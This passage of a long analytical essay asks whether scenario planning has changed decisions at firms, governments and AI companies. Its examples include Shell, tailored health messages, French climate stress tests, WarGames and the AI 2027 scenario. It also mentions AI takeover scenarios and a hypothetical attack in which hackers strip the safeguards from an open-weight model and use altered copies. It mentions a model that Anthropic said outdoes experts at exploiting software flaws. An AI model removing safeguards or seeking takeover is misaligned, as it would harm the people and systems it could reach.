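Experiments with individuals can separate things that happened together at Shell. The best known are the four in *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance* (1982), by Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter. In one, students visited householders in Arizona when cable television was new there. They described the advantages of cable to some and asked others to imagine themselves enjoying the same advantages. When later given the chance to subscribe, about 47% of those who had imagined using cable did so, compared with about 20% of those who had only received the information.

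The outcome was a real purchase, which is stronger evidence than answers to a questionnaire about intentions. Both groups heard about similar advantages, so the difference probably came from one group imagining themselves in the story. But the effect is very large for a few minutes' conversation, and an estimate from a single small field experiment may well be too high.

In the other experiments in the set, people who imagined being arrested or winning a contest came to think these things were more likely to happen to them, even though they had learned nothing new about crime or contests. Tailoring a scenario is supposed to improve an organization's estimates of what a precaution costs and how much loss it prevents. If it also raises the estimated probability for no good reason, tailoring could make the decision worse.

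A small change in the payroll firm's probability estimate could change its decision. With a standby contract in place, the firm should pay for staff training only if the probability of a supplier shutdown is above 5.3%, and its estimate is 5%. Suppose the operations director spends an afternoon imagining herself telling a hospital that its nurses won't be paid, and this raises her estimate to 6%. She will now recommend the training, although nothing about the supplier has changed.

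*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) tested self-relevance on a much larger scale, randomly assigning 7,624 American adults to one of 17 short exercises or a control group. Intentions to act, for instance by driving less or volunteering, increased most among people who imagined themselves living through a bad future caused by climate change. Imagining a fictional character in that future also increased intentions, but less. The researchers compared each exercise with the control group, so the difference between these two is less certain than the finding that both had an effect.

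Making the subject personal did not, on its own, reliably strengthen the intentions to act that people reported, whether they imagined a good future for themselves or filled in a lifestyle survey and received a personalized estimate of how various changes would reduce their carbon footprint. Those who received the estimate did come to think that such actions had more impact. Organizations that tailor a scenario mostly produce personalized numbers of this kind. But a large carbon footprint does little harm to the person responsible for it, whereas the payroll firm's new figure was a loss that the firm would suffer, so the firm had a stronger reason to respond.

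Sinclair and colleagues measured what people intended to do just after a short exercise, and many good intentions come to nothing.

### Tailored health messages

Health researchers have tested tailoring far more often than anyone else. In a typical study, people answer questions about a habit such as exercise, and a computer chooses advice to suit their answers. In 2010 Paul Krebs, James Prochaska and Joseph Rossi combined 88 such studies of smoking, diet, exercise and breast cancer screening, and found an average effect of 0.17 standard deviations. If the results follow a normal distribution, a typical person who received tailored advice did better than about 57% of the comparison group. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

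*Addressing Cancer Screening Disparities in Little Haiti, Miami, USA*, a review that covers this analysis, reports that 56% of women who received tailored material had a mammogram at least every two years, compared with 50% in the control groups. A gain of that size is useful to a health service that can send a million letters at little cost, but it would be modest for a firm that had spent four months tailoring a scenario.

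The comparison groups make the result harder to interpret. The Little Haiti review describes them as receiving nothing tailored, while *Effectiveness of Digital Interventions for Reducing Behavioral Risks of Cardiovascular Disease* lists the Krebs analysis under comparisons with no active treatment. If many of them received no advice, some of the benefit came from getting advice at all, rather than from tailoring.

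*A systematic review of three approaches for constructing physical activity messages* reports the two comparisons separately. The table shows how many studies found that people exercised significantly more after receiving tailored messages.

| What the comparison group received | Studies with a significant benefit from tailoring |
|---|---|
| No message about exercise | 6 of 6 |
| A general message about exercise | 1 of 6 |

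Three more studies in the second row showed a trend in favour of tailoring, or a benefit for some participants, so tailoring may still have a small advantage over general messages. But these six studies, which resemble the choice between a generic scenario and a tailored one much more closely than the others do, give tailoring only weak support.

Even if fitted scenarios clearly worked better, their fit might explain little of the difference. *A Systematic Review of Randomized Controlled Trials*, which covers computer-tailored advice on diet and exercise, notes that designers may have taken more care over the tailored programmes. The effects were generally small, and most of the evidence went no further than three months after people received the advice.

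These results carry over to organizations only in part. A householder can order cable television or go for a walk without anyone else's agreement, and she can cancel the subscription later. The payroll director has to persuade colleagues first, so the effect on an organization's decisions is probably smaller.

The effect of tailoring could also be larger for organizations than it was in the health studies. The exercise programmes adapted their messages to how ready each person was to change, but nearly everyone already knew that exercise is healthy. The payroll firm's contract check revealed a dependence on one AI supplier that no generic scenario could have included. Tailoring probably helps most when it uncovers this kind of information, and the health studies did not test that.

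### What companies do when they have to use scenarios

Climate policy provides evidence about how organizations use scenarios, because regulators and investors have pushed many large firms to use them. *Beyond Box-Ticking* (Wade and colleagues, 2026) examined the public reports of 24 major Australian companies in six sectors exposed to climate risk. According to a summary by Chermack and colleagues, who edited the journal issue in which the study appeared, most of the companies gave little detail about how they had built their scenarios, what they had assumed or how the results had informed strategy. Only some could point to concrete changes in investment, business model or risk management.

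The companies were not all using the same scenarios, so this is not clear evidence that shared scenarios don't work. Australian rules let them choose their own methods, and their temperature projections, data sources and other assumptions varied widely. Many were therefore free to fit scenarios to their own business but still didn't connect them clearly to a decision. Some hired consultants to do the work, which Wade and colleagues think may have deprived the companies of a chance to learn from it.

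Companies can choose not to disclose a scenario's influence, or can credit a scenario for a decision they would have made anyway. The study is therefore better evidence about disclosure than about decisions, and an investor who has to rely on disclosure would learn little from these reports.

The freedom to choose assumptions also makes companies hard to compare. Suppose two firms own identical coal mines. Each mine would lose 10 million dollars in value if the world cuts emissions slowly and 60 million if it cuts them fast. One firm publishes only the slow scenario and the other only the fast one, so an investor who reads both reports will think the first mine is much safer. Wade and colleagues warn that companies can choose scenarios that make them look good, and they call for clearer standards on methods, data and reporting.

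### Shared scenarios and a bank's own loans

Financial supervisors have tried a stricter approach, in which they write the scenarios and each bank works out what they would mean for its own customers. In 2020 the ACPR, which supervises French banks and insurers, ran a pilot exercise with nine banking groups and 15 insurers. All of them used the same paths for the economy and climate policy up to 2050. In one, governments delayed action and then had to cut emissions abruptly. Each bank estimated how many of its loans would go bad in each industry. For the later decades, it could also assume that it would change whom it lent to, so it had to think about its response as well as its losses.

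A bank can complete all these calculations without its loan officers doing anything differently. In its 2022 climate stress test, the European Central Bank found that only about a fifth of banks considered climate risk when deciding whether to grant a loan.

*Climate Stress Tests, Bank Lending, and the Transition to the Carbon-Neutral Economy* (Larissa Fuchs, Huyen Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) examines whether lending changed after the French pilot. It combines a comparison of participating and non-participating banks with a comparison of high-emission and other borrowers. Comparing French banks' lending before and after the pilot would not have been enough, because the pandemic and new climate policies affected all banks' lending in those years.

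Suppose, using invented numbers, that the participating banks raise interest rates by 0.5 percentage points for high-emission borrowers and 0.2 points for other borrowers, a difference of 0.3 points. At the other banks, the increases are 0.3 and 0.2 points, a difference of 0.1. The estimated effect of the exercise is 0.3 minus 0.1, or 0.2 points. The subtraction would remove the effect of a pandemic that raised every rate, or of a carbon tax that made high emitters riskier for every bank.

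Fuchs and her co-authors found that the participating banks charged high-emission borrowers more and lent them more. These borrowers became more likely to promise emission cuts and to assess how their projects would affect the environment. They did not reduce their direct emissions or drop suppliers with poor environmental records.

A higher interest rate is a commitment, so if the estimate is right, this counts as a decision change. It is the strongest evidence available that a scenario exercise altered what organizations did. Whether the change was an improvement depends on the supervisor's goal. It would satisfy a supervisor who wanted banks to charge for risk, but not one who wanted less money to go to polluters, at least until the borrowers kept their promises.

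The method assumes that, without the exercise, the gap between high emitters and other borrowers would have changed by the same amount at both groups of banks. That may not be true, because the banks in the pilot were volunteers and included the largest in France, which faced more pressure than most from investors and campaigners. They might have started charging high emitters more anyway.

The study also can't show that the banks changed their lending because they had applied the scenarios to their own loans. In the same exercise, they received the scenarios, did the calculations and knew that their supervisor was watching. A bank might raise its rates because it has discovered a risk, or because it expects the supervisor to ask about climate risk again next year. To separate these explanations, a study would need to include some banks that received the scenarios and the same attention from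 the supervisor but didn't analyse their own loans.

### What can go wrong with tailoring

Someone who doesn't want to act can usually find an assumption that makes action unnecessary. Before the payroll firm considered a standby contract, its threshold for training staff was 3.3%, assuming a month-long shutdown. Suppose a manager who dislikes the training argues that a week is more realistic. If losses shrink in proportion, training prevents only a quarter as much loss, and the threshold rises to 13.3%. If the firm puts the probability of a shutdown at 5%, it will no longer train its staff. Everyone in the meeting may agree that a week sounds reasonable, and nobody outside the firm will know that someone changed the figure.

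The leaders of the Johnson Space Center went further and replaced scenarios they disliked with their own. The new scenarios fit the organization more closely in the sense that they matched what its leaders already believed.

A scenario built around managers' concerns can also leave out whatever they aren't concerned about. Before 1973, Wack writes, Shell's managers thought in terms of drilling, building refineries, ordering tankers and expanding markets. If his team had written scenarios about what worried those managers, it might have produced four detailed stories about competition between petrol stations. He argued that a good scenario has to connect managers' concerns with what is happening outside the company. He also reports that managers didn't use some of his team's later scenarios, which he blames on the team having missed their deepest concerns. Planners who avoid that mistake by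 following managers' concerns too closely are likely to miss outside events like the 1973 oil embargo.

Broad scenarios have blind spots too. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani, 2005) lists developments whose importance Shell's planners missed or underestimated, including China's rise, the backlash against globalization and the new scale of terrorism, even though Shell looked at the whole world every three years. Two of the three authors worked for Shell, so their list of its failures is more credible than their list of its successes.

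Tailoring also takes time. In his French experiment, Wack found that writing each of the four scenarios in as much detail as a normal plan would almost quadruple the work. Shell could afford a permanent team of planners, but a payroll firm with 60 employees can't. Small firms that don't use a shared scenario will often have none.

### Shared assumptions, local consequences

Most of these problems shrink if one body sets the assumptions and each organization works out the consequences for itself. Shell came close to this in 1973, when its planners gave all its operating companies the same account of the coming disruption, which they called "the rapids". But the planners expected some governments to leave the response mostly to markets and others to intervene heavily, so each company had to develop its own strategy. Wack thought that without a shared picture, decentralized decisions would end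 in anarchy.

Cornelius and colleagues describe a more formal version from the early 2000s. Shell's global scenarios covered politics, the economy and energy, and focused scenarios then dealt with a country or a line of business. Managers proposing an investment had to show that it would hold up in both kinds of scenario. A gas project in West Africa, for example, would have to make sense both if protectionism rose around the world and if local regulations changed suddenly.

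The same approach could work for the supplier shutdown. A government could publish a scenario in which one large AI supplier closes for 30 days without warning, while its competitors stay open but have little spare capacity. Each organization would then do its own analysis, but could not shorten the shutdown or assume that it happens in a quiet month.

| Organization | What it works out for itself | Decision it tests |
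|---|---|---|
| Payroll firm | Which pay programs stop, and how many people miss a payday | Whether to sign a standby contract |
| Energy ministry | Which grid operators use software that depends on the supplier | Whether to require manual backup controls |
| AI laboratory | How many of the closed supplier's customers it could serve | How much spare computing capacity to keep |

The answers are comparable because everyone faces the same 30 days. The government can also add them up, which may reveal a problem that no single firm could see and that separately tailored scenarios would probably miss. Suppose 40 payroll firms all plan to rely on the same standby supplier, which can take on only ten of them. Each firm's plan looks sensible on its own, because the contract seems worth signing at any probability above 1.3%. But if a firm has only a one-in-four chance of being served, the contract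 prevents a quarter as much loss on average. The threshold then rises to 5.3%, so the contract is no longer worth buying at a probability of 5%.

When Shell made every business respond to its global scenarios on the same date, it found that the quality of the responses was uneven. Managers put more effort into strategy when they had a reason to, such as a large upcoming investment. A government that wants to add up organizations' answers needs them at the same time, so it will get some careless ones. It could collect a few basic figures from everyone on a fixed date and let each organization do the fuller analysis before its next major decision.

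Organizations that plan from the same assumptions also make the same mistakes. If every business in a company plans for oil at no more than $6.15 a barrel and the price goes to $13, they are all unprepared. With separate scenarios, their errors would differ, and some businesses might be ready by luck. The same would be true if every firm in a country prepared for a 30-day shutdown and the real one lasted three months.

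One remedy is to ask people outside the group that writes the scenarios. In a January 1971 paper, Shell's planners did not consider oil prices above $2.75 a barrel by 1975. Jefferson, who did not yet work for Shell, says the chairman of its British parent company asked him around that time for his best guess of the price after 1976, and he answered $10 to $12. People tend to remember their good guesses better than their bad ones, so this doesn't prove that outsiders forecast better. But asking him took almost no effort, and a scenario with oil at $12 would have been worth testing even if the planners thought it unlikely. A government could likewise require each organization to add one scenario of its own, written by someone who had no part in the shared set, and to report the results separately.

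## What have AI scenarios changed in governments?

The film *WarGames* is one of the clearest cases of fiction from outside government leading to a government policy. In it, a teenager breaks into the computer of NORAD, the North American air defence command, and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Ronald Reagan watched it on 4 June 1983. The following Wednesday, he met his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union. According to *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016), he put down his notes and told them the plot instead. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think".

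### How a film led to a computer security policy

Reagan wanted to know whether someone could break into the government's most sensitive computers. This was a much narrower question than whether a computer could start a nuclear war, and someone in the government could already answer it. Vessey's staff passed it to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA). Latham knew that the NSA had long been hacking into Soviet and Chinese communications systems, and he reasoned that other countries could someday do the same to the US.

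Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, had already warned in 1967 that a skilled intruder could get into a shared network and roam around it, but little came of his paper. When the screenwriters of *WarGames* asked him whether their plot was plausible, he told them that some officers left a way into NORAD's computer so that they could work from home at weekends. Ware's concern finally reached President Reagan through the film, helped by the connections of one of the screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan*, Lasker recalls that his parents used to have the Reagans to dinner and that he arranged the screening through Nancy Reagan's office.

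In September 1984, Reagan signed the directive *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). It set up a steering group of senior cabinet members and required agencies to protect sensitive unclassified information as well as secrets. It also authorised the NSA's director to examine government systems for weaknesses and to review agencies' security programmes and budgets every year. These measures set rules and assigned staff, so they would count as a decision change if the film caused them.

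A draft from a year earlier, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), makes the film's role less certain. According to its CIA cover note, a National Security Council staffer had gathered a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, less than 12 weeks after Reagan's question. Neither the draft nor the note mentions the film, but the note describes the inclusion of computers as a significant change in scope. Officials may have planned to update the old directive anyway and added computers because of the film. Kaplan, who interviewed participants and used records from the Reagan Library, credits Reagan's question with starting the whole process, and the dates are consistent with either explanation.

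Reagan's decision only partly survived. Members of Congress objected to giving the NSA, a spy agency, so much power over American computers, and in 1987 they passed a law that gave authority to NIST, a civilian standards agency. According to EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987*, the NSA then tried to win that authority back. The committee Reagan had ordered to draw up the detailed rules, the National Telecommunications and Information Systems Security Committee, was issuing security guidance for office computers in 1987 (*NTISSAM COMPUSEC/1-87*), contrary to MEL Magazine's report that it never formed.

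*WarGames* seems to have influenced Reagan less on subjects where he had already made up his mind. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched it with him, told MEL Magazine that Reagan had formed his opinions on nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union well before he saw any of the films at Camp David. Similarly, the most confident experts in the freight workshops were the least likely to change their judgements.

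### AI 2027 in the White House

*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. The next month, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance, who had read it, whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans might then be "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control.

Readers drew opposite conclusions from the exchange. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* argues that if the scenario's authors wanted officials like Vance to take a pause seriously, they failed completely, and that most readers take the story as a warning about losing to China. A commenter replied that it was "an immensely positive outcome" for any piece of writing if a vice president treated a pause as conceivable at all. But Douthat was the one who brought up a pause, and a politician who says "I don't know" may only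 be avoiding the question. Nobody had asked Vance the same thing before he read the scenario, so there is no earlier answer to compare. Vance also didn't mention in the exchange that he had asked anyone, as Reagan had, to check whether part of the story could happen to a government system.

*AI 2027* came out on 3 April 2025, too late to have started the administration's focus on winning. That January, when President Trump signed an order undoing much of his predecessor's AI policy, his adviser David Sacks told him, "We got to win", as Leo Schwartz of The Information reports. A few weeks later, Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", as quoted in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The scenario may still have strengthened a view that Vance already held.

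After Kokotajlo moved his forecast dates later, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that America had built "our entire national policy" around an idea without sound analysis behind it. He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was angry and felt he had been sold "a bill of goods".

If Marcus described Krishnan's reaction correctly, it shows that people in the White House were paying attention to the scenario's dates. An adviser might be angry that the dates moved because he had relied on them, or because he had spent months arguing with people who cited them. Krishnan had also worked to have federal law override state AI laws, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). That gave him a reason to publicize the change whether or not the scenario had ever influenced him.

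Marcus offers little evidence for the larger claim. He thinks the White House takes its cues from podcasts that promoted *AI 2027* and that Washington's talking points echo the scenario's themes, but he names no policy document or decision. He also treats the new dates as a sign that human-level AI was never going to arrive during Trump's term. A revised forecast can't establish that, and by November 2026 the same team had moved its dates earlier again. The forecast's accuracy also wouldn't show whether it influenced policy, because a government can act on a wrong forecast or ignore a correct one.

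### The AI Action Plan

If Marcus were right, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 would be an obvious place to look for the scenario's influence. The plan makes more than 90 recommendations to federal agencies. Dean Ball, who wrote most of it, described the process in *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, a Statecraft interview he gave soon after leaving the White House.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
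| January | Trump orders the plan |
| 3 April | The AI Futures Project publishes *AI 2027* |
| Late April | Ball's draft is about 75% similar to the final version |
| May | Vance says that he has read *AI 2027* |
| July | The White House publishes the plan |

Ball had about three weeks between the scenario's publication and a mostly complete draft. He says he had done most of his research before he joined the White House, which he found a poor place for developing new ideas. He also read many of the roughly 10,000 public comments, and found some about electricity for data centres very useful. He never mentions *AI 2027* in the interview.

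On this timetable, the plan is unlikely to have grown out of *AI 2027*, though the scenario could still have had some influence. The last quarter of the text changed after April, and Ball may have picked up ideas from people involved in the scenario. The interviewer didn't ask him about it.

Some of the plan's recommendations look like lessons from *AI 2027*, in which China steals an American model. For example, the plan calls for intelligence agencies to monitor Chinese AI laboratories and for a high-security data centre. But the Biden administration had already raised data centre security in its own roadmap, so such resemblances are weak evidence of where Ball got his ideas.

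Ball's account also suggests why a general scenario would have trouble getting attention in the White House. He says the chief of staff looks about ten days ahead. Agencies join a discussion if they have "equities" (a stake) in it, and Ball at first sent each agency only the parts of the plan that concerned it. Most agencies would therefore have first seen only a few paragraphs of the government's AI strategy, about their own work. A scenario about the whole world in 2027 has no obvious recipient in such a system unless someone first works out which parts concern which agencies.

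### The response to Claude Mythos Preview

Officials reacted much faster to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. Anthropic limited it to selected customers because, the company said, the model was better than human experts at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Sacks, who had often criticized Anthropic, told his podcast listeners to "take this seriously". He wondered whether the company's warnings were usually a tactic, but made an exception for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026).

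Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting. According to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*, which cites Bloomberg, the government asked banks including Goldman Sachs and Citigroup to use Mythos to search for vulnerabilities. A bank could directly measure part of its exposure by running this search, but not by reading *AI 2027*.

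Vance's concern grew after a White House briefing on Mythos, according to TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*. On a call with the heads of the largest AI companies, he said that models like Mythos could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants through cyberattacks that local governments weren't equipped to handle. *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* opens with this call. When asked a year earlier about AI getting out of control, he had talked about China. The dangers he described on the call were to organizations that have managers, regulators and computers that can be repaired.

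Despite his alarm, the government remained undecided about what to do. In early May, the White House was considering safety reviews for new models. *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (Axios, 2026) notes that many of the ideas were already in the Biden order that Trump revoked on his first day. Officials focused on the economy feared delaying useful products, while national security officials feared a major attack, and the proposals kept changing. In June, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that technology leaders at federal agencies still lacked clear directions for using Mythos on their own networks.

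These discussions eventually led to a mild executive order. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the people who want AI to advance quickly were still in charge.

The government took a more forceful step on 12 June, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all foreign nationals, wherever they were. According to *Inside combat στο Cloud Mythos 5*, on the Greek news site hashmag.gr, the company decided it could comply only by switching both models off. This was plainly a commitment, with immediate losses for Anthropic and its customers. The models' capabilities were presumably a large part of the reason, but relations between the company and the administration had been poor, which may also have contributed.

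### Did a demonstration move officials more than a story?

Officials did more in the ten weeks after Mythos than they are known to have done in the year after *AI 2027*, partly because they could check the claims about Mythos. It had reportedly found flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and in the Linux kernel, which runs many of the world's servers. Engineers can confirm such flaws, but nobody in 2025 could test whether an AI system would take over a fictional company two years later, as in *AI 2027*.

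But the two cases differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. Agencies were already responsible for dealing with cyberattacks, a familiar problem, while no department is responsible for AI takeover. The government could also act on Mythos at once by telephoning Anthropic or a bank. AI had also advanced for a year between the two, so the same officials might have taken *AI 2027* more seriously had it appeared in April 2026. Having read the scenario may even have helped Vance understand the implications of Mythos sooner. The timing allows for this, but no public evidence shows that it happened.

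Vance's warning also went beyond what Mythos had demonstrated. The model had found flaws in software, but it had not shut down a small town's water plant. To warn of that, Vance had to imagine who would use such a model, which targets they would choose and who would fail to stop them, which amounts to a short scenario. Officials in 1983 worked in the opposite order, starting with a story and then checking it against what the NSA knew from its own hacking. In both cases, a general danger became a concern about particular systems, and policy ideas were already available. These two cases suggest, but can't establish, that a demonstration and a story work better together than either does alone.

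Ball would probably object to the idea that officials need to be shown how a danger affects particular groups. He argues that Democrats do, because someone has to explain to them why biological risks matter to the teachers' unions, for example, but that Republicans respond to big objectives and so find it easier to take catastrophic risk seriously. Ball served in a Republican White House, and his comparison flatters his own side. It also doesn't fit the Mythos episode very well, since Republican officials became alarmed when they could see what the danger would mean for banks and hospitals.

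### Britain's scenarios for 2030

The British government has gone further than most in making AI scenarios part of ordinary policy work. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers and officials, developed its first set of scenarios in 2023 and published it in April 2025. An updated set, *AI Scenarios 2030*, followed in June 2026.

For the original set, GO-Science consulted more than 70 experts and chose five important and very uncertain factors: AI's capability, who has access to it, its safety, how widely people use it, and geopolitics. It gave each factor two extreme but plausible outcomes, which makes 32 possible combinations. The team then checked every outcome against every other and discarded combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

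In 2026 GO-Science kept broadly the same factors but made job losses a separate, sixth factor, so that a scenario could have everyone using AI without many people losing their jobs. The evidence needed more updating than the factors. METR estimates that the longest software tasks leading models could complete about half the time grew from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

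GO-Science deliberately kept the scenarios broad enough for every department to use. It wants officials to ask of each one, "if the world looked like this, what would it mean for my area?" Here is how the invented energy ministry from earlier might answer that question for its manual backup controls.

| Scenario | What GO-Science describes | What the ministry might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress slows, and security measures contain most harms | The controls would rarely matter |
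| Open Frontier | Progress slows, but security measures struggle to contain many harms | The controls would be useful against attackers with widely available models |
| Augmented Growth | Progress continues, systems are mostly secure, and humans still supervise most tasks | The controls would add a little safety, and staff could operate them |
| Transformation Economy | Progress continues, and most tasks no longer involve humans | The controls would be useless unless someone still practised running the grid by hand |
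| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at nearly everything, and misaligned systems pose severe risks | The controls might matter most here, if the ministry had installed them in time |

From the exercise, the ministry learns that it may need to pay for regular training as well as equipment, which it could easily have missed. It can't decide whether to buy either from the exercise alone, because GO-Science's report doesn't include the likelihood of each scenario, so the ministry would have to supply its own figures. If it gave Open Frontier a 25% chance, and a serious attack a 5% chance in that world, the probability of an attack from that scenario alone would be 1.25%. That is above the 1% threshold in the earlier example, so the ministry should buy the controls without waiting to find out how likely the other four scenarios are.

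GO-Science writes that departments across government have used its first set of scenarios to test policies, and that the scenarios are in regular demand. This is better evidence of uptake than a count of website visitors, because testing a policy takes work. But GO-Science doesn't name any department that changed a budget, a rule or a timetable as a result, either in its foreword or in its advice on using the scenarios. Outsiders can't distinguish a department that tested a policy and rightly left it unchanged from one that held a workshop and forgot about it.

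GO-Science offers to help departments apply the scenarios, so it could fairly easily record how officials ranked their options before and after a workshop, and what the department had funded a year later. Publishing even a few of these records, including some where nothing changed, would provide better evidence about the scenarios' value than the assurance that they are in demand.

### Canada and the European Union

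On 26 March 2025, a week before *AI 2027* appeared, the Canadian Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a day-long workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes five futures, which range from a stall in AI progress to a superintelligence that nobody can control. Two others involve superintelligence that obeys people, held either by several rivals who might go to war or by a single actor who might become a global tyrant.

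Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend that governments immediately start preparing for human-level AI or superintelligence to arrive within five years, and prevent anyone from building such systems until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable. Canada could not prevent this alone, and they acknowledge in the think tank's report that avoiding the worst risks depends on the countries with the leading AI companies. Canadian officials could act sooner on the report's suggestions to strengthen cyber defences and decide where to limit the use of AI, such as in critical infrastructure.

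Cass-Beggs and da Mota's summary doesn't identify a Canadian decision that followed the workshop. Such a decision would be hard to trace because participants could use what they heard but not reveal who had said it. The published recommendations don't necessarily reflect the participants' views, so it is unclear whether the officials who attended agreed with them or whether anyone took them to a minister.

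*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, gives European policymakers five scenarios with two endings each, so they can test a policy against different outcomes of the same events. In "Plateau", for example, AI progress slows and Europe benefits from open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. In one ending, these models stay cheap and useful, and AI becomes an ordinary tool. In the other, a research group removes the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model in December 2027, and hackers use altered copies to attack retailers, logistics networks and local governments. European governments had been reluctant to restrict such models because public services relied on them to protect sensitive data.

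An official in Brussels deciding whether to promote open-weight models in hospitals could test that decision against those two endings. In both, the hospitals would benefit from cheap software that keeps patients' records on their own computers. In the worse ending, they would also need protection from attackers using similar models, and it would need to be paid for before 2027. The think tank presents the scenarios as material for this kind of test, but its introduction gives no example of a European institution that has carried one out.

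## What have AI scenarios changed inside the companies that build AI?

The companies that build AI can easily see themselves in a takeover scenario, because the dangerous system could be theirs. Some of their founders worried about AI takeover before they started a company. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in April 2026, has made many of these founders' early emails public. The emails show the founders' reasons at the time, and this kind of evidence is missing for most government decisions.

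### Fear of Google and the founding of OpenAI

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. A month later he sent Musk a five-part plan for an AI lab, which The Verge (2026) lists among the trial exhibits. They and several others founded OpenAI that December.

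Musk gave a similar account in court, testifying that Google had all the money, computers and talent and that "there was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He also told the jury that AI "could kill us all" and mentioned *The Terminator*. According to Fortune (2026), he traced OpenAI's origins to Google co-founder Larry Page calling him a "specieist", meaning someone biased in favour of humans.

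Musk was recalling events from a decade earlier, and he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its original purpose, so he had a reason to stress how noble that purpose was. His emails from the time are better evidence that he had this fear. In 2016 he wrote that DeepMind, the AI company Google had bought two years before, was causing him "extreme mental stress". Tom's Hardware also quotes his complaint about its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In the same exchange, he told his colleagues to offer recruits more money because otherwise DeepMind would beat them. Fear of a takeover thus helped justify a larger payroll, although any start-up competing with Google for staff would probably have had to pay more anyway.

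In one email exchange, in January 2016, OpenAI's founders discussed a specific text, a blog post by Scott Alexander, who later helped write *AI 2027*. Alexander asked what would happen if an AI system's abilities grew very suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that in this scenario, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough computers build unsafe AI. He concluded that it would "make sense to start being less open" as AI got closer. Fortune (2024) noted that Musk accepted this.

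OpenAI later stopped publishing the details of its most capable models. By then it had competitors and investors, which gave it a commercial reason to keep secrets. Musk's lawyers accused it of becoming, in effect, a closed-source subsidiary of Microsoft. The email is good evidence that a scenario changed what the founders thought they should do, but OpenAI might have become just as secretive without the scenario.

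### Who should control the company

In 2017 OpenAI's founders argued over who would run it. Musk wanted to be chief executive as well as a major shareholder. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, objected in an email that this could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as humans across most kinds of work.

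In an email reproduced in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Sutskever and Brockman reminded Musk that he feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind. They wrote that they shared this fear, so it would be a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator. Musk had said that his colleagues' greatest power was that they could always leave. They answered that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter much more than any individual. They also doubted that Musk would give up control at that point, whatever he intended when they wrote.

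Sutskever and Brockman had applied a story about a rival to their own shares and job titles. This is tailoring in the sense used here, and it was relevant to a decision they were about to make. Musk did not get control, and Altman became chief executive.

They may also not have wanted Musk as their boss, in which case the dictatorship argument was a respectable way to refuse him. But in the same email they questioned Altman's reasons for wanting the job, so they weren't using the argument only against Musk. This is one of the best-documented cases of a takeover scenario being used in a decision at an AI company, though nobody can show that the founders would have decided differently without it.

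### Why the same fear can lead people to build faster

Altman's reasoning about Google has reappeared at Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI. According to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that the responsible course is to build the most powerful AI, with strong safeguards, before less careful competitors do. Axios also quotes a former technology executive who thinks AI executives' warnings are partly fundraising and partly ego, and a consultant who thinks the executives may be sincere. Both could be right, because a sincere warning can also help raise money.

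In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's purpose as a "Race to the Top", by which he means setting an example that competitors have to match, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For instance, when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do this. He admits that the approach works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

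Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a poor bargain. He thinks Anthropic encourages others to copy its safety practices but also to race towards superintelligence, and that the practices are nowhere near good enough.

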